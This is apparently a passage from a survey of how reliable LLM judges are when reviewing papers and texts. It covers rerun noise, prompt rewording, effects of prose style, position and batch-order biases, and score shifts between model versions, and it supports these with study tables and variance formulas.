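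Subtracting a judge's agreement after rewording from its agreement on identical reruns can make a noisy judge look robust. On the coherence task, Llama 3 8B always repeated its rating on a rerun but gave the same rating only 67% of the time after a rewording, a loss of 33 points. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating 63% of the time in both cases, so it appears to lose nothing, but its ratings were already so unstable that rewording could lower agreement little further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded results from judges that repeated fewer than 90% of their verdicts on identical reruns.

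With numerical scores, it is better to work with variances. Let $s^2$ be the variance between identical runs and $w^2$ the variance that wording adds. The average squared difference between two reviews of the same document is

$$D_{\text{rerun}} = 2s^2, \qquad D_{\text{reworded}} = 2(s^2 + w^2)$$

so $w^2$ is half the difference between the two. If the squared differences average 0.50 for reruns and 0.68 for rewordings, the standard deviation is 0.5 points between runs and 0.3 points between wordings.

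The fair human baseline is agreement among people given the same set of reworded instructions. Subasic and colleagues measured this with ten hired annotators, whose Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. Five models judging short texts averaged only 0.40 across five wordings, compared with 0.89 for reruns with identical wording. Agreement was higher on concrete questions, such as whether the evidence supported an answer (0.69), than on the general quality of a dialogue (0.26).

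Subasic and colleagues ran these tests at a temperature near zero. When they raised it to 0.7, kappa for identical reruns fell to 0.39, about the same as for rewording at the lower temperature. Someone who samples at ordinary temperatures might see little extra disagreement from rewording, because identical reruns would already disagree so much.

### Steady averages, unsteady reviews

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) is the largest test of both rewording and reruns on whole papers. Six models used a scale from 1 to 5 to score 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. Each model used five prompts. With each prompt, the four open-weight models reviewed every paper three times at temperature 1, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini reviewed it once.

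For each set of reviews, Hatzel and colleagues calculated the average distance between the model's scores and the human scores. This error varied by only about 0.02 points between reruns, but by up to about 0.25 points between prompts. Individual papers' scores varied much more between reruns. On average across the 20 combinations of open-weight model and prompt, 40.5% of papers got at least one differing score in three runs, and 22.1% got scores more than half a point apart.

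| Model | Papers with a differing score | Papers with scores more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 69% | 43% |

The average error is stable because random changes in the scores of different papers mostly cancel out. If those changes are independent, averaging over papers reduces noise by the same square-root rule as averaging over runs. With 984 papers, even a standard deviation of half a point per paper shrinks to 0.016. One would therefore expect a figure of 0.02 from quite noisy reviews.

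A new prompt tends to move most scores in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove a shared shift. For a single paper, though, a shift of 0.25 would be smaller than a standard deviation of half a point between runs, so the figures of 0.25 and 0.02 don't mean that the prompt matters twelve times as much as a rerun for that paper. Comparing average errors can also miss a shift. If one prompt makes every score half a point too high and another makes every score half a point too low, their average errors are the same size, although their scores differ by a full point.

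The five prompts also differed in more than wording. One gave the conference's acceptance rate and allowed half points, another required whole numbers, and a third asked for a strict senior reviewer who is skeptical by default. The 0.25 therefore reflects the effects of both phrasing and different standards. The scale also affected the reruns. With the half-point prompt, GPT-OSS-120B changed its score for 61.5% of papers, but by more than half a point for only 12.4%. With the whole-number prompt, it changed its score for 48.1%, always by at least a full point.

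### Score levels and rankings

Changing the prompt can make a reviewer harsher, change how it ranks the papers, or both. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024 from 1 to 10 under ten sets of instructions. The study compared these ratings with each paper's average human rating. The table shows nine of the ten sets.

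| Instructions | Average above human ratings | Average absolute error | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic review form | 1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| Form plus reviewer and ethics guidelines | 1.40 | 1.53 | 0.399 |
| The same plus advice to be selective | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| Past scores plus an order to lower ratings | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |
| Neutral tone | 1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
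| Constructive tone | 1.30 | 1.45 | 0.389 |
| Domain expert | 1.36 | 1.50 | 0.415 |
| Reviewer short of time | 1.36 | 1.49 | 0.407 |
| Critical tone | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |

The average rating moved by as much as 1.4 points, but mostly when the instructions changed the rating standard. The selective version, for instance, included advice to choose the lower rating when undecided. The neutral, constructive, expert and time-pressed versions are closer to paraphrases, and their average ratings were within 0.07 points of each other.

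Changes in wording that brought the model's scores closer to human scores did not improve its rankings much. Adding the advice to be selective cut the average error by more than a third but left the rank correlation almost the same. That change matters for decisions based on a fixed cutoff, but hardly at all for those based on rank. A user can correct a constant shift by subtracting it from every score, but cannot fix a ranking that way. Under the instruction to lower ratings, the model was to take about one point off its preliminary rating, or up to two for noticeable weaknesses. This brought the average score closest to the human average but produced the worst ranking.

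The rank correlations don't show whether two prompts rank the papers alike. Two sets of ratings that each correlate at 0.4 with the human ratings could correlate with each other at anything from −0.68 to 1. A direct test of alternate forms would correlate the ratings from one prompt with those from another.

Wording can affect rankings even when the instructions are close paraphrases. In the experiment with Gemma 3, rank correlations with one expert's scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.279 across equivalent wordings. Each correlation used the average of ten runs, so noise between runs is unlikely to explain the differences. No wording was best for every model, and the prompts that worked well for Gemma 3 tended to work badly for a small ChatGPT model.

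Averaging over several wordings improved the ranking more dependably than searching for the best one. In the notation above, the average of $k$ runs of one wording has an error variance of $w^2 + s^2/k$, while the average of one run of each of $k$ wordings has $(w^2 + s^2)/k$. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points between runs and 0.3 between wordings, the error is 0.34 points for ten runs of one wording and 0.18 points for one run of each of ten wordings. This assumes that all ten wordings are fair, because including a stricter one would change the standard.

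Another remedy is to restrict how the model uses the rubric. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared ways of scoring texts with GPT-4o-mini under original, reordered and paraphrased rubrics. Scores were fairly stable when the system first converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification, and tended to shift more when it relied on the rubric's raw text.

### Rewriting the paper

Well-written papers may also contain better research, so researchers have to change a document's style and keep its content to find out whether a model responds to the style. *Style over Substance?* did this with 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways: with features typical of native or of non-native academic English, and in a confident or a cautious tone. All four versions had to be grammatical and keep every claim, number and citation.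 Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10, with 5 or higher counting as acceptance.

The confident version of a sentence might say that a task "poses a clear methodological challenge", and the cautious version that it "appears challenging". The table compares the average scores of the two versions and gives the gap between them as a multiple of the standard deviation between reruns, which the researchers had measured on ten papers.

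| Reviewer | Confident | Cautious | Standard deviation between reruns | Gap in standard deviations | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.74 | 4.52 | 1.24 | 0.2 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
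| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models gave the confident versions higher scores on average. The gap never exceeded one standard deviation between reruns, so in a single review, random variation affects the score at least as much as tone does. But random variation helps each version equally often, so it does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one.

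The rerun figures help show how much of the difference between reviews of the native and non-native English versions is due to language. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached opposite decisions on the two versions for 22% of the papers, but the reversals were split almost evenly. It accepted 11.1% of papers only in the native version and 10.9% only in the non-native one. Its scores for the two versions differed by 1.2 points on average, less than the 1.4 points expected between two reruns of this model. None of the six models showed a significant overall preference for either version.

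The models may have shown no preference because the rewrite was too subtle to notice, so the researchers tested this by telling them to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often. The models could detect the difference, but under ordinary instructions it mostly did not affect their overall ratings.

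*Style over Substance?* concludes that models reward confident rhetoric, but its data point more to a penalty for heavy hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges (words such as "may" and "suggests") per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal academic prose. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a follow-up with three models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores every time. Adding emphatic words such as "clearly" to the cautious versions lowered scores too.

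Rewriting can also affect scores regardless of tone. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average score of 5.29, more than half a point above either the confident or the cautious version. One possible reason is that rewriting removed all references to appendices, which may have made the papers look less well supported. Comparing two rewrites avoids this problem because both went through the same process.

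The researchers also shortened the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three steps, on 126 papers. The model still scored confident versions higher than cautious ones with the two shortened prompts tested for that comparison. But its average score for the native and non-native versions rose from 4.3 to 4.7 as the instructions got shorter, about the same as the gap between its scores for confident and cautious prose. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, that change could affect many decisions.

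Li and colleagues varied more aspects of the writing. They used two models to rewrite 120 submissions to ICLR 2026 and five to review them. Emphasizing a paper's comparisons and results more raised its score by 0.29 points on average, and emphasizing them less lowered it by 0.30. Describing the paper's novelty more cautiously lowered the score by 0.35 points. Making the vocabulary and syntax more sophisticated or simpler changed scores by less than 0.02 points on average, which fits the lack of a preference between native and non-native English.

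Li and colleagues also found that rewriting tended to raise low scores and reduce high ones. Noise between runs would create this pattern even if the rewriting had no effect. A paper with an unusually low first score was probably unlucky, so its next score will tend to be higher.

### Should better prose count?

Li and colleagues accept that reviewers can legitimately judge clarity. Readers can't check or build on a paper they don't understand, and many review forms include a clarity score. If the score is meant to reflect the writing, a better-written version should get a higher score, so the two versions are not alternate forms of the same document.

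This argument applies better to the clarity score than to the others. In *Style over Substance?*, four of the six models rated the native versions as clearer, but their scores for soundness, significance and evidence changed little. Confident prose raised those three scores in all six models, although the methods and results were the same.

The models may have some reason to score cautious papers lower, because hedging carries information. "The method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", and authors who hedge nearly every claim may have reasons for doubt they don't state. The rewriting may also have slightly changed what the papers claimed. An automatic check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1, the lowest of the four, and 0.935 after the researchers deleted hedges and emphatic words. But a reviewer with the full paper can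 examine the evidence directly, and a weaker claim is easier to support with the same experiment. Caution might reasonably lower a score for significance, but it is hard to see why it should lower one for soundness.

Human reviewers may also respond to style, but there is less evidence for this. *Style over Substance?* cites a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, in which identical content got lower ratings when written in non-native-like English. They tested only abstracts and called the evidence preliminary. In a 2014 study of the journal *Stroke*, Saposnik and colleagues found lower acceptance rates for submissions from non-English-speaking countries, even after adjusting for other factors, but such a study cannot rule out differences in the research itself. In a simulated review in 2024, Sayegh and colleagues found a modest link between writing style and recommendations.

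These studies differ too much from the model experiments to show whether people or models are more sensitive to style. A fair comparison would give both the same rewritten papers and measure how much each person's scores vary between readings. Without that measure, an effect of style is hard to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency.

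## Changing the order of documents, options and criteria

A model reads its input as one sequence, so the items must appear in some order. Position bias is a tendency to favour an item because of its position in the input. Four kinds of order can affect a review.

| What changes place | How it could affect the verdict | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Two documents in a comparison | The model may tend to choose the first or the second | Swap them |
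| Several documents in one session | Earlier documents may shift the standard for later ones | Put the same document after strong ones and after weak ones |
| Rubric items or score options | The model may prefer options in certain places, and its score on one criterion may affect the next | Rotate the list so that every item appears equally often in every place |
| Material within a long document | The model may give some places less weight | Move a passage without rewording it |

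### The swap test

Suppose a model chooses the better paper in each of 100 pairs. It compares each pair ten times, five with paper A first and five with paper B first. Two runs with the same order produce the same choice 98% of the time. The table counts the pairs by the model's usual choice in each order.

| | Chooses A when B is first | Chooses B when B is first |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A when A is first | 44 | 16 |
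| Chooses B when A is first | 4 | 36 |

The model prefers the same paper in both orders for 80 of the 100 pairs. Of the other 20, it picks whichever paper comes first in 16 and whichever comes second in 4. The 98% agreement between reruns doesn't measure this effect, because those reruns all used the same order.

The *position flip rate* is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the order is reversed, here 20%. A separate figure shows whether the changes lean one way. If $F$ is the share of pairs in which the model always chooses the first paper and $S$ the share in which it always chooses the second, the first paper wins more than half the time by

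$$b = \frac{F - S}{2}$$

Here $b$ is 0.06, so the first paper wins 56% of the time. If the 20 pairs had split evenly, $b$ would be zero, but the order would still decide a fifth of the verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues) tested 15 models on short texts and also measured stability across reruns, consistency across orders and balance between positions separately.

With only one run per order, some flips are random. If two runs in the same order disagree at rate $r$ and two runs in opposite orders disagree at rate $f$, the share of pairs with a steady preference for one position is

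$$\frac{f - r}{1 - 2r}$$

provided that all pairs are equally noisy. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) has the figures for this calculation. It tested Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, on pairs of short statements from political science. Jev chose the same winner in 98.6% of identical reruns, but reversing the order changed 8.8% of its choices in one study and 8.5% in another. The formula puts the steady part at 7.6% and 7.3%. Jev leaned towards the second statement in one study and had almost no overall lean in the other, so similar flip rates came with different values of $b$.

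Other models, also judging short texts, changed their verdicts more often. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared chatbot replies that contained advertising, and swapping the order of the replies changed 31% of verdicts on average. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reported rates of 25%, 44% and 76% for three small models. Random guessing would give 50%, or 67% with ties as a third option, so the model with the 76% rate was mostly choosing by position.

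The position a model prefers can depend on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared summaries and favoured the second one in 83% of the cases where order affected the verdict. Yagubyan reports that the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction that works for one task could therefore worsen the results on another.

### Twenty-one judges in both orders

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models at temperature zero. They used three benchmarks of short texts. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, along with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct verdicts, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

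The study had three protocols. In the agreement protocol, each model judged every item once, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the human labels. In the consistency protocol, 17 of the models judged each pair three to five times in both orders. The bias audit also used both orders and recorded the length of the answers.

On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappas. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, since a verdict could be A, B or a tie. But with that much chance agreement, 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called ties. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement on all pairs, so roughly half of the gap comes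 from leaving out ties and half from the correction for chance. The average gap was smaller on the other benchmarks, at 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

The next table shows seven of the judges. Test-retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across identical runs, and position bias is how far the first answer's win rate is from 0.5.

| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Position flips, MT-Bench | Position flips, JudgeBench |
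|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both test-retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10, a combination Norman and colleagues call the consistency–bias paradox. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability and the largest position bias of any judge in the study.

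The position bias figures need caution because they don't fit the flip rates. By the formula for $b$, a judge that always picks a winner must have a flip rate at least twice its position bias. Nine of the 17 judges break this rule. Qwen 3 8B, for example, should have a flip rate of at least 38%, but its measured rate is 18.9%. Ties are probably the reason. If a judge called 38% of pairs ties and had no preference for either position, the first answer would win only 31% of the time, and the published measure would give a bias of 0.19. The flip rates are therefore better evidence, and they support the same conclusion, since Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict on a rerun but changed it on 19% to 37% of pairs after a swap.

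Order mattered more on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, for most judges. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest models in the study, flipped less often on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the models' reasoning before the verdict, so the results may differ for models that reason at length.

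The judges' rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. The judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, as correlations between length difference and verdict were below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who finds test-retest reliability above 0.95 also check that position bias is below 0.10. That limit is lenient, because if a judge has to pick a winner, a bias of 0.10 means that the winner depends on the order in at least a fifth of the pairs.

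### Ranking whole papers in pairs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, ranked 7,158 whole papers from ICLR 2024 by having GPT-4o mini compare randomly chosen pairs. They combined the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a quality score $\beta$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores. *DIAL* (2026) cites versions of this model, dating back to the 1970s, that can include an order effect. If paper $i$ comes first, such a model could take the form

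$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma)}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the advantage of coming first. With $\gamma = 0.24$, a paper beats an equally good one 56% of the time when it is first and 44% when it is second. If its quality score is 2 points higher, it wins 90% of the time when it is first and 85% when it is second. Order therefore matters most between close rivals.

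In a large ranking, randomizing the order is usually enough. With 100,000 comparisons, each of the 7,158 papers takes part in about 28. If $\gamma$ is 0.24, luck in how often a paper comes first typically changes its share of wins by about one percentage point, while random variation in the outcomes of so few comparisons changes it by about nine. However, randomizing the order doesn't measure the position bias or protect a paper whose result depends on a single comparison.

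When the model compared papers with each other enough times, the ones it ranked highest averaged 20.0 citations, while the conference's own choices averaged 19.4. When the model rated papers one at a time, its top papers averaged only 11.4, because most of the ratings were 6 or 7. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* used human review scores as the standard instead of citations. In that study, comparisons lost their advantage once each method had a cutoff suited to how it used its scale.

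Some rankings also depend on the order in which comparisons are processed. Elo, a rating system from chess, updates both ratings after each match, so the same results can produce different final ratings if they are processed in a different order. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem because it uses all the results at once.

### Several documents in one session

People who mark one document after another can be influenced by the earlier ones in two ways. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* distinguishes contrast, in which a weak essay makes the next one look better, from assimilation, in which it pulls the next score down, and reports assimilation in its own data on essay raters. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* describes contrast in medical exams, where examiners who had just seen good performances gave borderline candidates lower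 scores and were generally unaware of the effect.

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested for the same effect in four models, all now old, that scored short passages for relevance to a search query. The same moderately relevant passages followed either irrelevant or highly relevant ones within a single call. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 model gave them lower scores after highly relevant passages. This contrast effect matches an earlier finding by Scholer and colleagues about human assessors. The larger Llama 2 model showed contrast in the shortest batches, no clear effect in longer ones and a slight opposite effect, called assimilation, in the longest.

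This matters in current abstract screening because putting many abstracts into one call saves money. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) screened studies for five software engineering reviews, with either one or 20 abstracts per call. Batching changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions, depending on the review, and between 1.3% and 14.0% of GPT-5 mini's.

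Whether batching raised or lowered the share of studies that Llama included depended on how many were eligible. Batching raised the share by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the studies were eligible, and lowered it by 25 points in the one review where 53% were. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may shift towards including a middling share of each batch, though one balanced review is little evidence for this.

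Overall accuracy can hide these changes. In one review, batching raised Llama's F2 score, an accuracy measure that gives extra weight to finding eligible studies, from 0.37 to 0.46. Batching made 85 decisions worse and improved only 29, but the score rose because those 29 were eligible studies that the model had missed without batching.

Comparing batches with single abstracts does not isolate the effect of order. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) screened 790 references in batches of up to 790. They ran each condition ten times but kept the references in the same sequence, so their study does not isolate the effect of order either, and its confidence intervals leave out any variation that a new sequence would cause. Batch size mattered for some models. GPT-5 mini found 88% of the eligible references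 in batches of 200 but 48% in batches of 400, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still found 98% with all 790 in one call.

Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, examined the effect of order. Three models scored 160 conference abstracts in batches of ten, and average scores did not differ significantly between the first position and the tenth. Randomly reassigning the abstracts to new batches changed average scores little or not at all. These results are reassuring about averages but don't rule out contrast effects. An abstract may gain from weak neighbours in one batch and lose from strong neighbours in another, leaving the average unchanged.

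A better test puts each abstract into several random batches and also reruns one of the batches unchanged. As with rewording, the variance added by the other abstracts in the batch is half the difference between the average squared score change across batches and the average squared score change on the rerun. Reviewing one document per call removes this source of variance. Human markers can't forget the previous essay, so being able to review each document separately is an advantage for models, but users lose it if they batch documents to save time or money.

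### Rubric items and score options

A rubric that lists five scores with descriptions is in effect a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open-weight models favoured certain positions in that list when scoring chatbot answers, summaries and stories. The researchers rotated and reversed the options so that each score appeared twice in each position over ten runs. A model that ignores position would then choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts.

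When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often (28%, against 17% for the last), and GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. On a rubric that runs from 1 to 5, a preference for the last option would raise scores, so part of a model's apparent leniency may come from the order of the options.

The order of the criteria also mattered when a model scored several at once. Xu and colleagues put each criterion in every position in the list and compared its average score in the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions. The gap averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts, and reached 0.8 points for one criterion. The effect was significant in 58 of 60 tests. Changing the temperature did not affect the models' tendency to choose certain score options, and more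 reasoning reduced it only in some cases.

Such shifts can change which text ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four texts per prompt, once by their scores with the score options in the usual order and once by their average scores over ten orders. The top text changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because whole-number scores often tie and averaging usually separates them.

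### Material within a long document

Hida and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues of the "lost in the middle" effect, in which a model's performance depends on where the relevant information appears in a long input. If this happens in a review, two papers with the same serious limitation could get different scores because one mentions it in the introduction and the other on page 20.

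To test whether an error's position in a paper affects its reviews, a researcher can insert the same error near the start, middle or end, run several reviews of each version, and compare how often they mention the error and how much the score drops. The passage containing the error has to make sense in every position. A robustness check or a note on missing data can usually be moved, but a definition that later sections rely on can't. Human reviewers should get the same versions, since they also skim. The ranking, screening and rubric experiments above did not move material inside a paper, so they don't show how large this effect is for whole-document reviews.

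### Remedies and their costs

For a single important comparison, the simplest remedy is to run both orders and average the results. This takes two runs instead of one, but it is much more useful than running the same order twice. Xu and colleagues measured how much different strategies improved agreement with human scores. Ten runs in one order achieved only 8% of the improvement from using ten different orders of the score options, while three different orders achieved 70% and five achieved 87%. Agreement improved mainly for models with a strong position bias.

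Averaging both orders doesn't create a preference where the model had none. In the example with 100 pairs, 20 would be ties, and someone would have to decide them another way.

Giving the model one document per call removes the influence of neighbouring documents, but the instructions must be repeated in every call. If the eligibility criteria take 500 tokens and each abstract takes 300, screening 20 abstracts separately uses 16,000 input tokens, compared with 6,500 for one batch. The model also cannot compare documents. Liu and colleagues found that abstracts received lower scores in batches of ten than on their own, and that the batch scores agreed better with human reviewers. A user could keep some of the benefit of comparison by including the same few reference documents in every call, so that every abstract has the same neighbours.

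Assessing each criterion in a separate call removes the effect of criterion order, but the model then has to read the paper eight times for a rubric with eight criteria. Rotating the order of the criteria over three runs takes only three readings and averages out part of the effect.

Instructions take less computation but are less dependable. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, telling the models to ignore the order of the score options reduced the bias by only about 1%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) prompted models to adopt a personality. A prompt for high openness reduced the influence of earlier passages in all eight test conditions for Llama 3 70B, but in only two for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not check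 whether the resulting scores were more accurate.

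## Replacing the model with a newer version

If a user has a model review the same paper in May and again in November, the second review may come from a different model. In the meantime, the provider may have changed the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software that runs it, or which model the name refers to. Scores from an immediate rerun differ only because of noise between runs, but scores from reviews months apart may also differ because of these changes.

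Suppose a new version changes scores by $\delta$ points on average, and the change varies between documents with variance $u^2$. If the variances between runs are $s_{\text{old}}^2$ and $s_{\text{new}}^2$, the average squared difference between an old and a new score for the same document is

$$D_{\text{later}} = s_{\text{old}}^2 + s_{\text{new}}^2 + \delta^2 + u^2$$

If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, the average change $\delta$ is 0.8 and $u$ is 0.4, the expected squared difference between the old and new versions' scores is 1.30, compared with 0.50 for an immediate rerun. As with a reworded prompt, subtracting a constant corrects $\delta$ but not $u$.

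### What can change, and who changes it

Some model names always refer to one fixed model, while others refer to the newest version. According to Google's *model versions* page, an auto-updated Gemini alias switches to each new stable model. Anthropic says that names from its 4.6 generation onwards, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, refer to fixed models whose weights and configuration it does not update, but some short names for its earlier models point to the latest dated release.

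A model update can affect a study overnight. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini model labelled the same 150 short answers on two consecutive days, and its labels shifted although the researchers had changed nothing. They then kept to one version of Gemini and rescored the comparisons that spanned the update.

The software around a model can change even when the model's name stays the same. Guo ran the Claude models through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which adds standing instructions to every request. Replacing those instructions with one line cut the share of papers that Claude Opus 4.6 would accept from 82% to 57%, but changed none of the 24 ratings by Claude Opus 5.5.

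Researchers can also cause the change themselves by revising the prompt. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 3,563 peer reviews as relying mostly on impressions, mostly on explicit evidence, or on a mixture of the two, or as containing no evaluation. The model saw each review but not the paper. An early check of the labels' stability gave a kappa of 0.09, barely better than chance, because the prompt had been revised and not because the ratings were unstable. The researchers then froze the prompt and tested stability on a fixed set of 100 reviews, dropping any with malformed output.

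| Comparison with the prompt frozen | Reviews | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two runs | 76 | 84% | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 84 | 71% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85 | 33% | 0.14 |

The two Claude versions agreed with each other far less than models from two different companies did. Rare labels cannot explain the low agreement, because the figures imply a chance agreement of only about 22%. The older version more often labelled short reviews as containing no evaluation. Chen and colleagues reran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their main results came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the retest kappa of 0.77 doesn't show how stable those results are.

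### Twenty models on papers under review

Guo's study is the most detailed on how version changes affect reviews of whole papers. Twenty models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027 in November 2026, before the conference made its decisions. Each model received a paper's main text and the official review form, then rated the paper and estimated its percentile among all submissions. A rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 counted as accepting the paper. The table shows the results for two product lines on the same sample of up to 24 papers.

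| Model | Released in 2026 | Papers accepted | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% | 45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | early September | 79% | 75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | late September | 33% | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 8% | 58 |
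| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% | 56.5 |

In their reviews of these papers, people gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of cases.

Guo then preregistered the analysis and tested the oldest and newest version in each model line on randomly drawn submissions. On 183 papers, the share accepted fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. On 60 papers, it fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In total, 127 papers went from accept to reject and none went the other way, a result too one-sided to come from noise between runs.

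Newer models were not always harsher. Every generation of OpenAI's models accepted between 0% and 29% of the papers. Across the three companies, six of the eleven changes from one generation to the next lowered the share of papers accepted by 25 to 71 percentage points, and the other five changed it by no more than 12.

Telling the models the acceptance rate did not help. When the prompt stated that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and asked for ratings to match, Opus 5.5 still accepted 12% and Opus 4.6 accepted 92%. A model that reviews one paper at a time can follow this instruction only if it can estimate accurately how the paper compares with the rest. Under the original prompt, Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, so it would have accepted more than half of all submissions even if its percentiles had been accurate. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen,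 by contrast, had similar thresholds, at about the 60th percentile, but the newer model placed the same papers much lower.

The models' rankings changed less than their ratings. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, while two runs of one version correlated at 0.94 and 0.87 on the main sample. When each version accepted its own top 30%, the two versions agreed on about 46.5 of 56 papers (kappa 0.60), compared with 32 when they used their raw ratings. The Gemini pair also had a kappa of 0.60 with the top-30% method.

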